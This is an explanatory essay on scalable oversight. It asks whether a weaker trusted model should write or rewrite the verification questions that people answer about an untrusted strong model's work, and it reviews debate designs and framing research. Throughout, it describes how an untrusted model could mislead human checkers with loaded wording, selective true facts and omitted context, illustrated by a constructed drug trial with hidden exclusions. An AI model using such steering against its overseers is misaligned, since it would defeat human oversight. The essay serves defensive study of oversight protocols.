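# Should a trusted weaker model rewrite or write the questions that human checkers answer?

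## How a person comes to answer questions written by the model under check

Scalable oversight research studies how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check. In several proposals, the system lays out a justification, the chain of steps that supports its answer, and a person answers a short question about one or two of those steps. In many of these proposals, the system under check also writes the question, or the statement that the person has to judge. A system trying to get a wrong answer accepted could choose questions and wording that help it do so. One possible remedy is to have a second AI model, which is weaker but which the overseers have better reason to trust, reword the questions, put them into a standard form or write them itself. Few experiments test this remedy directly, so most of the case for or against it rests on related experiments or on reasoning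 alone.

### Why people do not check the whole output

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras consider a language model that drafts a legal contract. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions, so every passage has to be right, and only human judgement can settle whether it is. Yet if experts read the entire contract, their work produces only one verdict to train the model on.

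Even a short output can be hard to check. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) imagine a model that goes through hundreds of pages of company records and returns one yes or no for each law the company may have broken. The obvious way to check those answers is to read the records.

Some researchers already face this gap. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of off-the-shelf coding agents a topic or a whole field, access to the literature and an instruction to make progress. Within weeks the agents had produced notes, draft papers and formal proofs that Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate would take them months to review. They found no major scientific error in the part they checked. Checking sound work still takes time, because it involves reading the original sources and reproducing results (*Managing Verification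 Debt*, 2026).

Human reviewers have a poor record of finding errors even when they read a whole document. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes a study in which a journal gave 607 peer reviewers reports of medical trials with nine major errors planted in each. On average the reviewers found 2.6. *Keep calm and carry on* gives the results for each of the three papers, which had between 418 and 522 reviewers each. The average ranged from 2.58 to 3.0 errors, at most a third of the total. Haste does not seem to be the whole explanation, because *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* summarises a trial of reviewer training at the *British Medical Journal* in which reviewers spent just under two hours on a manuscript. All these papers were by human authors who were not trying to hide the errors. Reviewers would presumably find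 fewer errors if an AI system were trying to hide them, but these studies did not test that.

A correct verdict on a whole document is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a reader can reject a bad argument for the wrong reason. In *FindTheFlaws*, a collection of worked solutions in which experts have marked the errors, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) point out that most oversight studies score only whether the judge was right to accept or reject. Far fewer check whether the judge found the actual error.

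### A few small questions instead

The alternative is to split the justification into steps that a person can judge one at a time, and to ask about only a few of them. This kind of procedure treats the person as a *human oracle*. In the theory of computation, an oracle is a black box that answers queries. Here the oracle is a person or a panel, and the queries are *verification questions*, short questions that each check one step of a justification. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions and with two AI models debating each other, the number of human judgements can stay fixed however long the contract grows.

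An example from Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, shows why a few questions can be enough. An AI agent doing social science claims that a modelling assumption is justified because most of the published papers support it, and it lists two thirds of the papers as supporting. If the claim is false, at most half of the papers support the assumption, so at least a sixth of all the papers (2/3 − 1/2) are wrongly listed. A paper picked at random from the list then has at least a one in four chance of being a false entry, since (1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 1/4. Ten independent picks would catch the agent about 94% of the time. A few picks are not enough if the agent lists only 50 papers out of 99, because a single false entry could flip the majority and somebody would have to check all 50. Li and colleagues therefore make the agent lose if its argument relies on so small a majority.

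The arithmetic depends on the person recognising a false entry when shown one, and the person judges the entry as the agent worded it. In Li and colleagues' scheme, an opposing model chooses which sub-claim to pursue, but the agent defending the research first breaks its own claim into sub-claims.

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) face the same dependence in a purely mathematical setting. When their checking procedure inspects a step, the model under check supplies both the question that supposedly arose there and the oracle's supposed answer. The procedure can easily check the answer by querying the oracle. Checking that the question is the one that should have arisen is harder, and much of their construction exists to do it. They have the great advantage that a formal computation determines what the question should have been, whereas no formula determines the right English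 question to ask about a medical trial.

In some tasks, the person could choose the questions instead. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, describe an organiser who wants to know whether a conference schedule has clashes. If the schedule has to meet J requirements and the organiser checks one at random, a faulty schedule fails the check with probability at least 1/J, however the model has defended it. This works because the task comes with a list of requirements. A person checking a long argument in an unfamiliar field has no such list and may not know where to look. Zhang and colleagues add that even when the person chooses the questions, the model's replies can steer which one they ask next.

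In other designs, an AI model chooses what to check. In one version of the set-up in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a separate verifier model is instructed to target the weakest sub-claim in the answer. In Chain-of-Verification, which Zhang and colleagues cite, the model that gave the answer also writes the questions used to check it.

### What the notation for a human oracle leaves out

Theorists often write the human oracle as a function:

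H: X → ΔY

X is the set of possible questions, Y is the set of possible answers, and ΔY is the set of probability distributions over those answers. Each question x maps to one of these distributions, for instance "yes" with probability 0.9 and "no" with probability 0.1. The answer is probabilistic because people differ, and because the same person may answer differently at another time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues begin with a simpler version, in which each string of text maps to a fixed yes or no, and then let the answer vary at random.

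In this notation, x is the text of the question. "Did fewer treated patients die?" and "Was mortality lower in the treated group?" might mean the same thing to a doctor, but they are different members of X, and the definition doesn't require H to give the same answer to both. The notation doesn't represent the content that two wordings share, or who wrote x and why. Whoever writes the question can therefore choose, from many wordings with the same content, the one for which H(x) is most convenient.

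The theory allows for human error. Chen and colleagues suggest guarding against it by rephrasing a question, or putting it to several people, and taking the majority answer. Rephrasing helps only if wording can change the answer. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which sets out what would have to be true for debate to make an AI system safe, explicitly assumes that human judgements are reliable enough over the relevant distribution of questions. But a model that writes the questions influences that distribution. A panel that errs on one ordinary question in a hundred may err far more often on questions that a capable system has selected. According to *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, debaters in early human experiments could already win by using ambiguous language.

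Even if a human's answer H(x) is always correct, x can be the wrong question to ask. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) describes the equivalent problem for software that checks research results. The software examines a formal statement or a script, which may not match what the author claimed in the paper. If the script uses a different subset of the data, the verdict is "still correct, but about something else".

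### Trusted and untrusted models

The *untrusted model* is the strong AI system whose output is being checked. It may be entirely honest, but its overseers can't rule out that it is trying to get a wrong answer accepted.

A *trusted model* is a weaker AI system that its overseers have good reason to believe is not trying to deceive them. This trust concerns only the model's intent, so it can still misread a table or miss the point of an argument. Recchia and colleagues use "trusted" slightly differently, for the AI judge or verifier that gives the verdict. Here the human oracle gives the answer, and the trusted model only writes or rewrites the question.

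The trusted model is the weaker one because overseers can measure a model's ability more easily than its intentions. They have, so far, no dependable way to read a strong model's intentions, and good behaviour under test proves little, since a deceptive model would also behave well. To measure ability, they can set a model problems about how a deceptive system would operate and about the model's own situation, such as how much of its output a person is likely to read. A model that does badly on these problems is very unlikely to manage a sustained deception, so overseers can trust it. A stronger model solves the problems, so overseers can't rule out deception by it this way. If they had a reliable method for inspecting a model's motives, they could trust a strong model too, provided its motives were good.

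The UK AISI research agenda includes the question of how human raters can best use any help they have from other AI agents that, like the raters, are less expert than the model being trained.

### A drug trial and four ways to ask about it

The following example is constructed. Nobody ran this trial, and it is no evidence of how often such things happen.

A drug trial has 200 patients in the treated group and 200 in the control group. In each group 60 patients die, so mortality is 30% on both sides and the drug has made no difference. The untrusted model, which has the job of analysing the data, drops 25 treated patients who died before day 30. It drops no controls. That leaves 35 deaths among 175 treated patients, or 20%, against 60 among 200 controls, still 30%. The model reports that the drug lowers mortality, and offers this verification question for the human oracle:

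> After the standard 30-day run-in, 35 of 175 treated patients died against 60 of 200 controls. Does this confirm lower mortality?

The person has not read the trial file, though they can open a document in it if a question refers to it. The figures in the question are correct as counts, and 20% is lower than 30%. The question mentions the 30 days, but a reader would naturally assume that the rule applied to both groups. If 25 of the controls had also died in the first month, the same rule would have given 35 deaths among 175 controls too, and there would have been no difference between the groups.

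An *exposing question* is a verification question whose correct answer reveals the flaw. For this trial, one would be:

> Were deaths before day 30 left out of the treated group only?

The correct answer is yes, and a person with the list of excluded patients could give it in a minute or two.

A trusted model could do several jobs between the untrusted model and the person. Writing any question involves two decisions, what to ask and how to word it. A *paraphrase* is new wording that is meant to keep the question's meaning. A *canonical form* is a fixed template or restricted vocabulary that every question must use. In *authoring*, the trusted model chooses both the subject and the wording. The table shows the trial question as it might reach the person under each arrangement.

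| Arrangement | Who decides what to ask | Who decides the wording | What the person might read |
|---|---|---|---|
| The untrusted model's wording stays | Untrusted model | Untrusted model | "After the standard 30-day run-in, 35 of 175 treated patients died against 60 of 200 controls. Does this confirm lower mortality?" |
| A trusted model paraphrases | Untrusted model | Trusted model | "Following a 30-day run-in, 35 of 175 patients on the drug died, and so did 60 of 200 controls. Was mortality lower, higher or the same on the drug?" |
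| A trusted model puts the question into canonical form | Untrusted model | Trusted model, within the template | "Outcome: death. Period: after 30-day run-in. Treated: 35 of 175. Control: 60 of 200. Claim: mortality is lower in the treated group. True or false?" |
| A trusted model authors the question | Trusted model | Trusted model | Possibly "Were deaths before day 30 left out of the treated group only?" and possibly "Is 35 of 175 a lower rate than 60 of 200?" |

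The paraphrase drops the words "standard" and "confirm", and the template keeps only the question's figures, but in both rows the untrusted model still picked the subject. Wording a question and choosing its subject are not fully separate decisions. The template in the table has no field for exclusions in each group, and adding one would already settle part of what to ask. In the last row, the trusted model can ask the question that would expose the problem, or it can use its turn to ask about arithmetic that nobody disputes.

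Rewriting can also cause *meaning loss*, a change of sense that alters the correct answer or hides the flaw. If the paraphrase had dropped the run-in as a needless detail, the person would have lost the only hint that some deaths were missing.

When a trusted model controls more of the question, the untrusted model has less room to steer the person's answer. But the check then depends more on the trusted model, which is weaker and may garble the question that would expose a problem or fail to write it at all.

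## How a question can steer its answer, and how much of that lies in the wording

A question can steer its answer through single words or through the facts it leaves out. A competent trusted model can change the words, but it cannot supply the missing facts if it sees only the question.

The table sorts the ways a question can steer its answer by what a rewriter would have to change to remove them. It again uses the untrusted model's question about the drug trial as the example: "After the standard 30-day run-in, 35 of 175 treated patients died against 60 of 200 controls. Does this confirm lower mortality?"

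| Means of steering | In the drug-trial question | What a rewriter would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Tone and loaded words | "Standard" makes the run-in sound routine, and "confirm" makes the result sound settled | Single words |
| Presuppositions and leading form | The opening phrase takes for granted that the run-in applied to both groups, and the last sentence leans towards a yes | The build of the sentence, and sometimes what it asserts |
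| Answer options and their order | Yes or no, with no way to reply that the figures don't settle the matter | The list of permitted answers |
| Context shown or left out | Nothing about the 200 patients with whom the treated group began | The information supplied, which the rewriter must get from somewhere else |
| The choice of which true thing to ask about | A comparison of two death rates that is correct as arithmetic | The subject of the question |

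The boundaries are not sharp. "Standard", for instance, is a loaded word that also props up the presupposition about both groups.

### Words, sentence form and answer options

In the best-known test of a single word's effect, Loftus and Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, showed people films of car accidents and asked some of them how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other. Viewers whose question used "collided", "bumped", "contacted" or "hit" instead gave lower estimates. A week later, the people who had read "smashed" were more likely to say they had seen broken glass, although the film showed none.

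Loftus and Palmer asked about the speed of a car, which is a matter of fact, so wording can shift factual answers as well as opinions. But the viewers had only their memory of a film to go on. One verb would probably have less effect on a person who can open the trial file while answering, though Loftus and Palmer did not test this.

Their result also suggests that removing loaded words is harder than it sounds. "Smashed" is more vivid than "contacted", but it also describes a faster collision. If the cars did smash into each other, a rewriter that substitutes "hit" removes information. If they barely touched, "smashed" was false as well as vivid. A rewriter that has only the question can't tell which happened.

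Sometimes no neutral word exists. Survey researchers study wording with a split ballot, which gives each half of a sample a different version of the question. In the classic example, fewer people say the government should forbid speeches against democracy than say it should not allow them, though both answers describe the same policy. A trusted model rewriting such a question has to use one verb or the other, but it can use the same one every time, so that the untrusted model no longer determines which verb the checkers see.

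People can also answer differently when the same numbers are worded differently. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked 152 people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving everybody and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. Another 155 people got the same choice described in terms of deaths. Only 22% of them chose the certain option when it was worded as "400 people will die".

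Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among experts (university faculty and physicians), but they give no figures, so it is unclear whether the shift was smaller in those groups. A bigger reason for caution is that their question had no correct answer, because people were reporting a preference between the programmes, whereas a verification question usually has an answer that somebody can work out.

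Another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments did have a right answer. They gave 150 people two decisions about money side by side, and 73% picked a combination of options that was $10 worse than another available combination however the gamble turned out. Only 3% picked the better combination. They then added up the sums in each combination for 86 other people, all of whom chose the better total. This is encouraging for the idea of helping people by rewriting questions, because only the presentation had changed. The rewrite worked because the original question already contained every number it needed.

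A two-stage game from the same article resembles the drug trial more closely. Players have a 75% chance of being eliminated at the first stage with nothing. Those who reach the second stage get either a sure $30 or an 80% chance of $45, but they must choose which before the game starts. Of 85 people, 74% chose the $30. Tversky and Kahneman offered 81 others the same odds and prizes in a single step, as a 25% chance of $30 or a 20% chance of $45, and only 42% chose the $30. They explain the difference by proposing that people judged the two-stage game as if they had already reached the second stage.

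The phrase "after the standard 30-day run-in" may affect a reader in a similar way, since it places the reader after the missing patients' deaths. No experiment has tested this analogy. If the analogy holds, it also shows a limit of rewriting. A rewriter can merge the two stages of the game by multiplying the odds, but merging the two stages of the trial requires knowing how many treated patients died in the first month, a number missing from the question.

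Experiments with AI-written answers have also found that tone can affect factual judgements. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), participants judged whether a statement was true, read an AI response and then judged again. Detailed responses in a moderately confident tone shifted people most, though in a surprisingly large number of trials participants ended up going against the AI. Detailed answers also contain more claims, so their effect may not come from wording alone. *JANUS* (2026), a test of how language models distort true information, cites earlier findings that the order of arguments and the precision of numbers affect how readers interpret them.

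The order of the answer options is the easiest thing to fix, because an overseer can shuffle them without a language model, much as experimenters balance the position of the correct answer. Adding an option, such as "the figures do not settle this", is a larger change, because it alters the possible answers as well as the question. In the drug trial, that option might matter more than any rewording, because a careful person who noticed the uneven group sizes could choose it.

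### Steering with true statements

A question's wording doesn't show what its author left out. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, tested how far true statements alone can mislead 14 language models, using 1,090 rumours about six news events. Each model read accurate posts that together made a rumour look plausible, though no single post established it. Twelve of the 14 models accepted the rumours more than 65% of the time. In one case, the posts about a siege in a Sydney café included a count of 13 people, and a model took that to be the number of hostages.

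Checking each post for accuracy would have found nothing wrong. Further review did not help much either. When Hu and colleagues took a majority vote of five copies of a model, acceptance was still 59.6% to 75.0%, depending on the group of models. When another model judged the posts and the five reports together, acceptance was 57.7% to 69.5%.

The respondents here were language models, and people might do better or worse. The rumours were unsupported by the posts, but not necessarily false. The order and presentation of the posts were also deliberate, so the acceptance rates don't isolate the effect of selecting facts. A separate experiment on six of the smaller models comes closer to isolating it. When Hu and colleagues removed the one post that most raised a model's belief in the rumour, the model's acceptance of it was reversed in 15.5% of cases on average, compared with 4.8% when they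 removed another post at random.

Hu and colleagues found that an overseer can't detect steering well by looking for items that move the respondent unusually far, because good evidence moves a model in much the same way as a misleading hint. They had more success with a program that checked whether any single post directly established the rumour and passed its finding to the model. This made decisions more accurate by between 5.6 and 29.0 percentage points across the models and settings they tested, without changing the wording of the posts.

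Studies of human readers also suggest that content matters more than manner. In a randomised experiment, Allen, Tohidi and colleagues (2025) found that falsehoods were no more persuasive than selective facts (*Falsehoods Offer No Persuasive Advantage over Selective Facts*). In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI tried to talk people out of conspiracy beliefs. When its instructions ruled out evidence and reasoned counterargument, belief fell by only 3.8 points, an estimated 7.2 points less than in the ordinary version, so very roughly a third of the effect remained. In another version, the researchers warned participants that the AI would try to persuade them, and belief still fell by 9.1 points.

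That experiment differs from a verification question because the AI was arguing for the truth and had a whole conversation to do it. But it gives a rough idea of how much a question might still steer its answer if a rewriter could remove all the rhetoric but had to keep the facts.

The choice of which true point to raise also affects people's views. In *When Information Affects Attitudes*, researchers asked people which beliefs lay behind their views on a political issue. They then showed some participants a factual argument against one of those central beliefs, and others an argument against a relevant belief they had not mentioned. Both arguments weakened the belief they addressed, but the argument against a central belief changed people's overall attitude more, and for longer.

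People also tend not to correct for a biased choice of what to ask about. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reviews research on the "positive test strategy", the habit of testing an idea by looking at cases where it ought to hold. Suppose a hidden rule is "increasing numbers", and somebody suspects that it is "numbers rising by two". They try 8, 10, 12, learn that this fits, and become more confident in the wrong rule because they don't allow for having tested only cases that were bound to fit. Similarly, when a verification question is about a sound step in a flawed justification, the checker correctly answers yes, and the yes looks like support for the whole argument.

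All of this can happen without an AI model plotting it. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) examined paltering, the use of true statements to mislead, before and after a model was trained on human ratings of its answers. In a statistical model of how much users benefited, the penalty associated with paltering grew from 0.49 to 0.89. Paltering went from being about as harmful as making unverified claims to being the most harmful of the techniques compared.

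In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people checked facts with the help of an AI system, and some of them saw explanations that picked out relevant parts of the evidence. Those people relied on wrong advice no more than people who saw no explanation, and they were fairly alert to evidence that the AI had taken out of context. The researchers warn that noticing this may be harder with longer or more complex documents, which is where an overseer would most want to ask a few small questions instead.

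### What people did when they checked a model's answers

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied a situation closer to that of the human oracle, because some participants checked a model's answers with questions the same model had written. They recruited 106 freelancers in Britain to work through 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants first estimated the probability that each answer was correct. They then saw the answer from OpenAI's GPT-4, knowing that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half of them also received six questions that GPT-4 had written to help people evaluate that answer.

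The questions did not help. Participants who had them got 73% right and participants without them got 74%, a difference well within chance. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so people would have done slightly better by accepting every answer it gave. In the first of the experiment's two waves, the group with the questions did significantly worse than the group without them.

Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their research, even when the answer was wrong. The research still had some value, since their confidence rose less when the answer was wrong than when it was right. But the model's questions reduced this rise for right answers and did not reduce it for wrong ones.

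The participants' notes suggest this happened because many of them took the absence of any contradiction as support for the AI's answer. One followed all the suggested questions, found nothing that specifically disputed the answer, and concluded that the AI must be right.

Recchia and colleagues then sent experts the suggested questions for the 12 answers that GPT-4 had got wrong. On average, the experts thought that 39% of the questions, and 55% of those GPT-4 had marked as high priority, would lead a non-expert towards the correct answer. All 12 sets contained at least one useful question, but the participants had no reliable way to tell which questions were useful.

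The experts were judging where each question would lead a person's research, which depends mainly on the question's subject, so rewording all six questions would presumably have left the 39% about the same. GPT-4 was not trying to hide its errors, and a model that was would presumably offer fewer useful questions. The experiment didn't test either of these predictions. It also used a model from 2023 and people without expert training. A newer model might write better checking questions, but its wrong answers might also be harder to detect.

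In a preliminary experiment, 192 people each discussed four hard two-choice questions with a chatbot. Half began the conversation immediately and got 69% right, significantly less than the chatbot's 75% on its own. The other half first saw arguments for both answers and got 73%, which was not significantly different from the chatbot's score. In *Confirmation bias*, a longer version of the paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) add that the arguments for both sides improved accuracy on the questions where the model was wrong. The question wording was the same for both groups, but the context differed.

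### What nobody has measured yet

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Askell predicted that different ways of asking would interact differently with human biases, and called for experiments with people to find out how. Much of that work remains to be done. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues note that researchers have rarely applied the literature on context effects and anchoring to judgements of open-ended text. So Tversky and Kahneman's 50-point shift can't be used to estimate how much rewording a verification question would change a human oracle's answers.

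UK AISI's research agenda lists several open questions, including how much small changes in the input alter the outcome of an oversight procedure that involves people. UK AISI knows of no earlier experiments on this. A direct test would be to give human checkers the same verification questions in several wordings that keep the same meaning.

It is also unclear which questions to a strong model help people tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a chatbot had done better on factual questions than either the chatbot or unaided people. Conversations that ended in a correct answer were shorter than those that didn't, averaging 4.5 turns against 5.6. This may be because harder questions take longer to discuss, but Recchia and colleagues suspect that people answered what they already knew and otherwise accepted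 what the model told them. If so, their questioning contributed little.

UK AISI also raises the open question of whether people can judge an AI model's trustworthiness from the tone, confidence or crispness of its messages. They can often do this with human experts, even in fields they don't know. If it also works for AI models, a rewriter that flattens the tone of every question would remove useful evidence as well as a means of steering the answer. A model that is good at deception could presumably fake these signals, so the loss would be greatest with models that mislead unintentionally.

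### What a perfect paraphrase would remove

Suppose the trusted model rewrites every question perfectly, using the plainest words available and keeping everything the question states and asks.

Rewriting the question would remove most of the steering by tone. The exceptions are words like "smashed", which convey a fact as well as a mood, and pairs like "forbid" and "not allow", where every choice has some slant.

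Paraphrasing would also remove the leading form, since a question that invites a yes can be made open without changing its subject. Presuppositions are harder to remove because they are part of what the question states, so a faithful paraphrase has to keep the run-in. If the trusted model instead writes a question about whether the run-in applied to both groups, that question is far better, but it is a new question rather than a paraphrase. A paraphrase can also put the answer options in a neutral order and balance "lower" with "higher", but it can offer "the figures do not settle this" only if the model's instructions let it add answers.

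Rewording a question does not change the subject or context that the untrusted model chose. A person could correctly answer a perfect paraphrase of the drug-trial question without learning that any patients were missing.

No study has measured how much of the steering in verification questions comes from wording and how much from content, so we don't know how much of it a paraphrase would remove. Even a good measurement on today's questions might overstate the benefit, because an untrusted model that expects a paraphrase has no reason to use loaded words and would do better to steer through what the question asks about and what it leaves out.

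## The case for leaving the questions to strong models and guarding against error in other ways

If an untrusted model steers checkers mainly by choosing what to ask about, someone else has to ask about what it leaves out. In the drug trial, that means noticing that 25 patients are missing from one group only. A weak model might notice this in a short trial file, but it is much less likely to find a comparable flaw in a long proof or a large program. If it can't find the flaw, it can only write a question that exposes it by luck. A second strong model has a better chance of finding the flaw and asking about it.

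*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a code review. One AI system writes a large change to a program, and another looks for faults. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for one input, and the coder defends the function by tracing its steps. The reviewer then picks out one step, a call to a software library, and the coder cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the version running in production differs from the documented one. A person can quickly look up the version without understanding the rest of the program, but only a system that had understood the program would have thought to ask about it.

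A weaker rewriter could spoil that question by shortening "the library version in production" to "the library version". The person might then look up the documented version and find nothing wrong. The rewriter would probably also fall further behind the strong models over time. Developers can train a reviewer from the same model as the coder, so the two improve together, but a trusted model has to stay weak enough for its overseers to rule out deception.

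The overseers don't need to trust the reviewer either. Developers reward it for finding faults in the first model's justification, which makes it a *critic*, and the first model can reply. Where even a critic might miss the flaw, designers rely on random sampling, or accept only arguments that hold up even if some answers are wrong. Li and colleagues cite experiments giving some evidence that debate helps limited AI judges. The guarantees of the three designs below, however, rest on mathematical proofs about idealised models and people.

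| Design | Who writes the questions | Who picks the ones a person answers | What the guarantee requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate | An agreed procedure sets the steps, and the model under check fills in the text | An opposing model | The model can write out its whole argument in steps that people could check |
| Debate by fractional block sensitivity | The model under check | Chance, with odds that an opposing model works out | No small set of errors overturns the conclusion |
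| Single-prover proof | A known computation | Chance | The computation tolerates a small share of wrong answers |

### An agreed procedure and an opponent that points

In doubly-efficient debate, two models dispute whether one of them correctly carried out an agreed procedure. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The researcher writes a plan in ordinary English: search for studies, drop any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks, and run a specified statistical analysis. Model A carries out the plan and records everything needed to show that it followed each step, such as the passages that justify keeping a study. Model B examines the record and can stop the debate at any step it flags as wrong, and people then check only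 that step.

People may disagree about whether a study has a clear flaw, so A has to state a probability. Suppose A drops a study and estimates that three quarters of people would call it clearly flawed. If B objects, human raters answer the question. A wins if the share who call the study clearly flawed is close enough to three quarters, and otherwise B wins.

The researcher's plan largely determines what the questions are about, since each question asks whether A did some part of the plan properly. In the drug trial, one step in the plan might be to count deaths among all patients who entered the trial. B could then point to A's count for the treated group, and the raters could compare it with the list of patients.

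This protection weakens if the model also writes the plan, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow. The researcher then asks only whether caffeine helps, and A produces a plan with a justification for each step. The agreed procedure is to check that every step is clearly correct and then carry out the plan. In the drug trial, A's plan could include the step "apply the standard 30-day run-in". B could point to that step, but in the formal protocol B can give only a location in A's record, so it can't tell the raters what they need to know, that A applied the rule to a single group. The reviewer in the code example could explain such a problem because it wrote its own objections.

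The number of human judgements stays fixed as the task grows, but it may still be large. It depends on K, which measures how strongly the human answers affect the outcome. If the chance of a yes shifts by at most 1 percentage point on every question, the chance of a final yes from the whole procedure shifts by less than K percentage points. The published protocol sets d = 150K and requires 192 × d² × log 100 samples of human judgement on a disputed step, which is about 20 million when K = 1. These constants come from a proof, and a practical version could presumably use far fewer samples. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' computer-checked proof also uses different constants. But the number of samples grows with the square of K, so the design best suits procedures that don't depend heavily on small differences in human opinion.

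Model A also has to write out its whole argument in a form people could check. In the code review, the coder would have to document how and why every piece of the program works before anyone raised an objection.

### Sub-claims that the model writes and chance selects

Recursive debate avoids this by filling in detail only where the models disagree. One model splits its claim into sub-claims, its opponent picks one to dispute, and the first model splits that one, until a person can judge what is left. This works only if the opponent can tell which sub-claim is false. *Debate update* (2020) reports that in tests with human debaters and judges, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*. It is a serious difficulty for the case for strong models, because an opponent may know a conclusion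 is false and still be unable to find the question that would expose it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues responded with *prover-estimator debate*. The model being checked, which they call Alice, still writes the sub-claims. The opposing model, Bob, gives each sub-claim a probability of being true, instead of choosing one to attack. Alice then has to argue that one of these probabilities is too high or too low. If the argument has a flaw that neither model can find, Alice can't reliably point to a mistake in Bob's numbers, and Bob wins.

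A true claim can also lose if its truth depends on small changes in the probabilities, so an honest Alice needs a more stable argument. The guarantee against false claims holds only on average over many questions, and Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's. An earlier version of the main proof defined stability wrongly, and the July 2026 version corrects the definition.

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) presented the design in a post, *Prover-Estimator Debate*. Beth Barnes, who had worked on *Debate update*, replied that the technical work was impressive but should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Irving has commented that later oversight experiments were too underpowered to detect the problem. If he is right, their not encountering obfuscated arguments is little reassurance that strong opponents can find well-hidden flaws.

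Li and colleagues' design follows from prover-estimator debate, but Bob picks a sub-claim at random instead of estimating probabilities. When the agent falsely claimed that two thirds of the papers in its field supported it, each random pick had at least a one in four chance of hitting a false entry, whether or not Bob knew which entries were false.

Li and colleagues generalise this with a measure of how fragile an argument is:

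1. Give each sub-claim a weight of zero or more, so that any set of errors large enough to overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1.
2. Among all the ways to do this, choose the one with the smallest total weight. That total is the *fractional block sensitivity*, written ρ (rho).
3. Draw a sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight. If the conclusion is false, the chance of drawing a false sub-claim is at least 1/ρ.

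Suppose the agent's field has 300 papers and the agent lists 200. At least 50 of those entries must be false for the majority to disappear, so each listed paper gets a weight of 1/50, and ρ = 200 × 1/50 = 4. If the agent instead lists 50 papers out of 99, one false entry is enough, so each listed paper gets a weight of 1, and ρ = 50. The debate rules limit ρ, and Alice loses at once if a split exceeds that limit.

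Most arguments need several rounds of splitting. After d rounds, the chance that Bob has reached a false claim is at least 1 in ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, that is 1 in 64, so about 190 repetitions, each ending in one human judgement, would catch a false conclusion 95% of the time. If every split had 99 sub-claims, checking them all would take 99³, or about 970,000, judgements.

These guarantees are stronger than those of prover-estimator debate, because they hold for every individual question and honesty is each model's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that a checker that can only ask people questions and read their answers cannot do much better in this setting. The proof assumes that all the questions at the bottom of the argument are different.

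The limit on ρ excludes many ordinary arguments. If a conclusion needs every one of n steps to be right, as in a typical proof, then ρ = n. The drug-trial analysis is like this, because one bad exclusion rule ruins it. An honest analyst would have to look for several independent lines of support, which may not exist.

Alice writes all the questions in this design, and for a simple rule such as a majority vote, an ordinary computer program could do Bob's job. This weakens part of the case for a strong critic, because random sampling protects against error without anyone needing to know where the flaw is.

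But sampling only finds false sub-claims. Alice could split "the drug lowers mortality" into "35 of 175 treated patients died after the run-in" and "60 of 200 controls died". Both statements are true, so Bob wouldn't catch a lie however often he sampled them. Li and colleagues' proof rules this out by requiring the sub-claims to imply the original claim. They add that people must be able to verify this easily. In the drug trial, people would have to notice that the split contains nothing about who was missing from each group. Somebody still has to think of the question that exposes the problem, but now they have to do it when deciding whether to accept the split.

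### Questions that a known computation fixes

Chen and colleagues do without the opposing model. They argue that debate needs two equally able models, at least one of them truthful, and that this may be unrealistic. In their design, the model under check is the *prover*, and it has to convince a *verifier* who acts for the overseers:

1. The prover carries out the whole computation and lists every question for the human oracle together with the oracle's supposed answer.
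2. The prover sends the verifier a short digital fingerprint of the list, which in practice prevents it from changing an entry later.
3. The prover gives a cryptographic proof that the questions on the list are the ones the computation would ask, given those answers, and that the answers lead to the claimed result.
4. The verifier picks entries at random, and the prover reveals them. A person answers those questions, and the verifier rejects the result if any answer differs from the one on the list.

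The design requires the computation to be *ε-robust*, meaning that its result stays the same as long as no more than a fraction ε (epsilon) of the answers are wrong. A prover therefore has to falsify more than that fraction of the answers to pass off a false result.

The verifier checks q = 2/ε entries, which is 40 questions when ε = 0.05. If more than 5% of the answers on the list are false, the chance that 40 random picks all miss them is at most 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. With 80 questions, it falls below 2%. These numbers are the same whether the list has a thousand questions or a million.

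Of the three designs, this one gives the untrusted model the least control over the questions. The computation determines them exactly, so the model can't substitute a more convenient wording. But someone must specify the computation in advance, including how it generates each question. Chen and colleagues list as an open problem the case where nobody has such a specification. That case includes much of what overseers would most want to check, such as an argument in a field where no one knows beforehand which questions matter.

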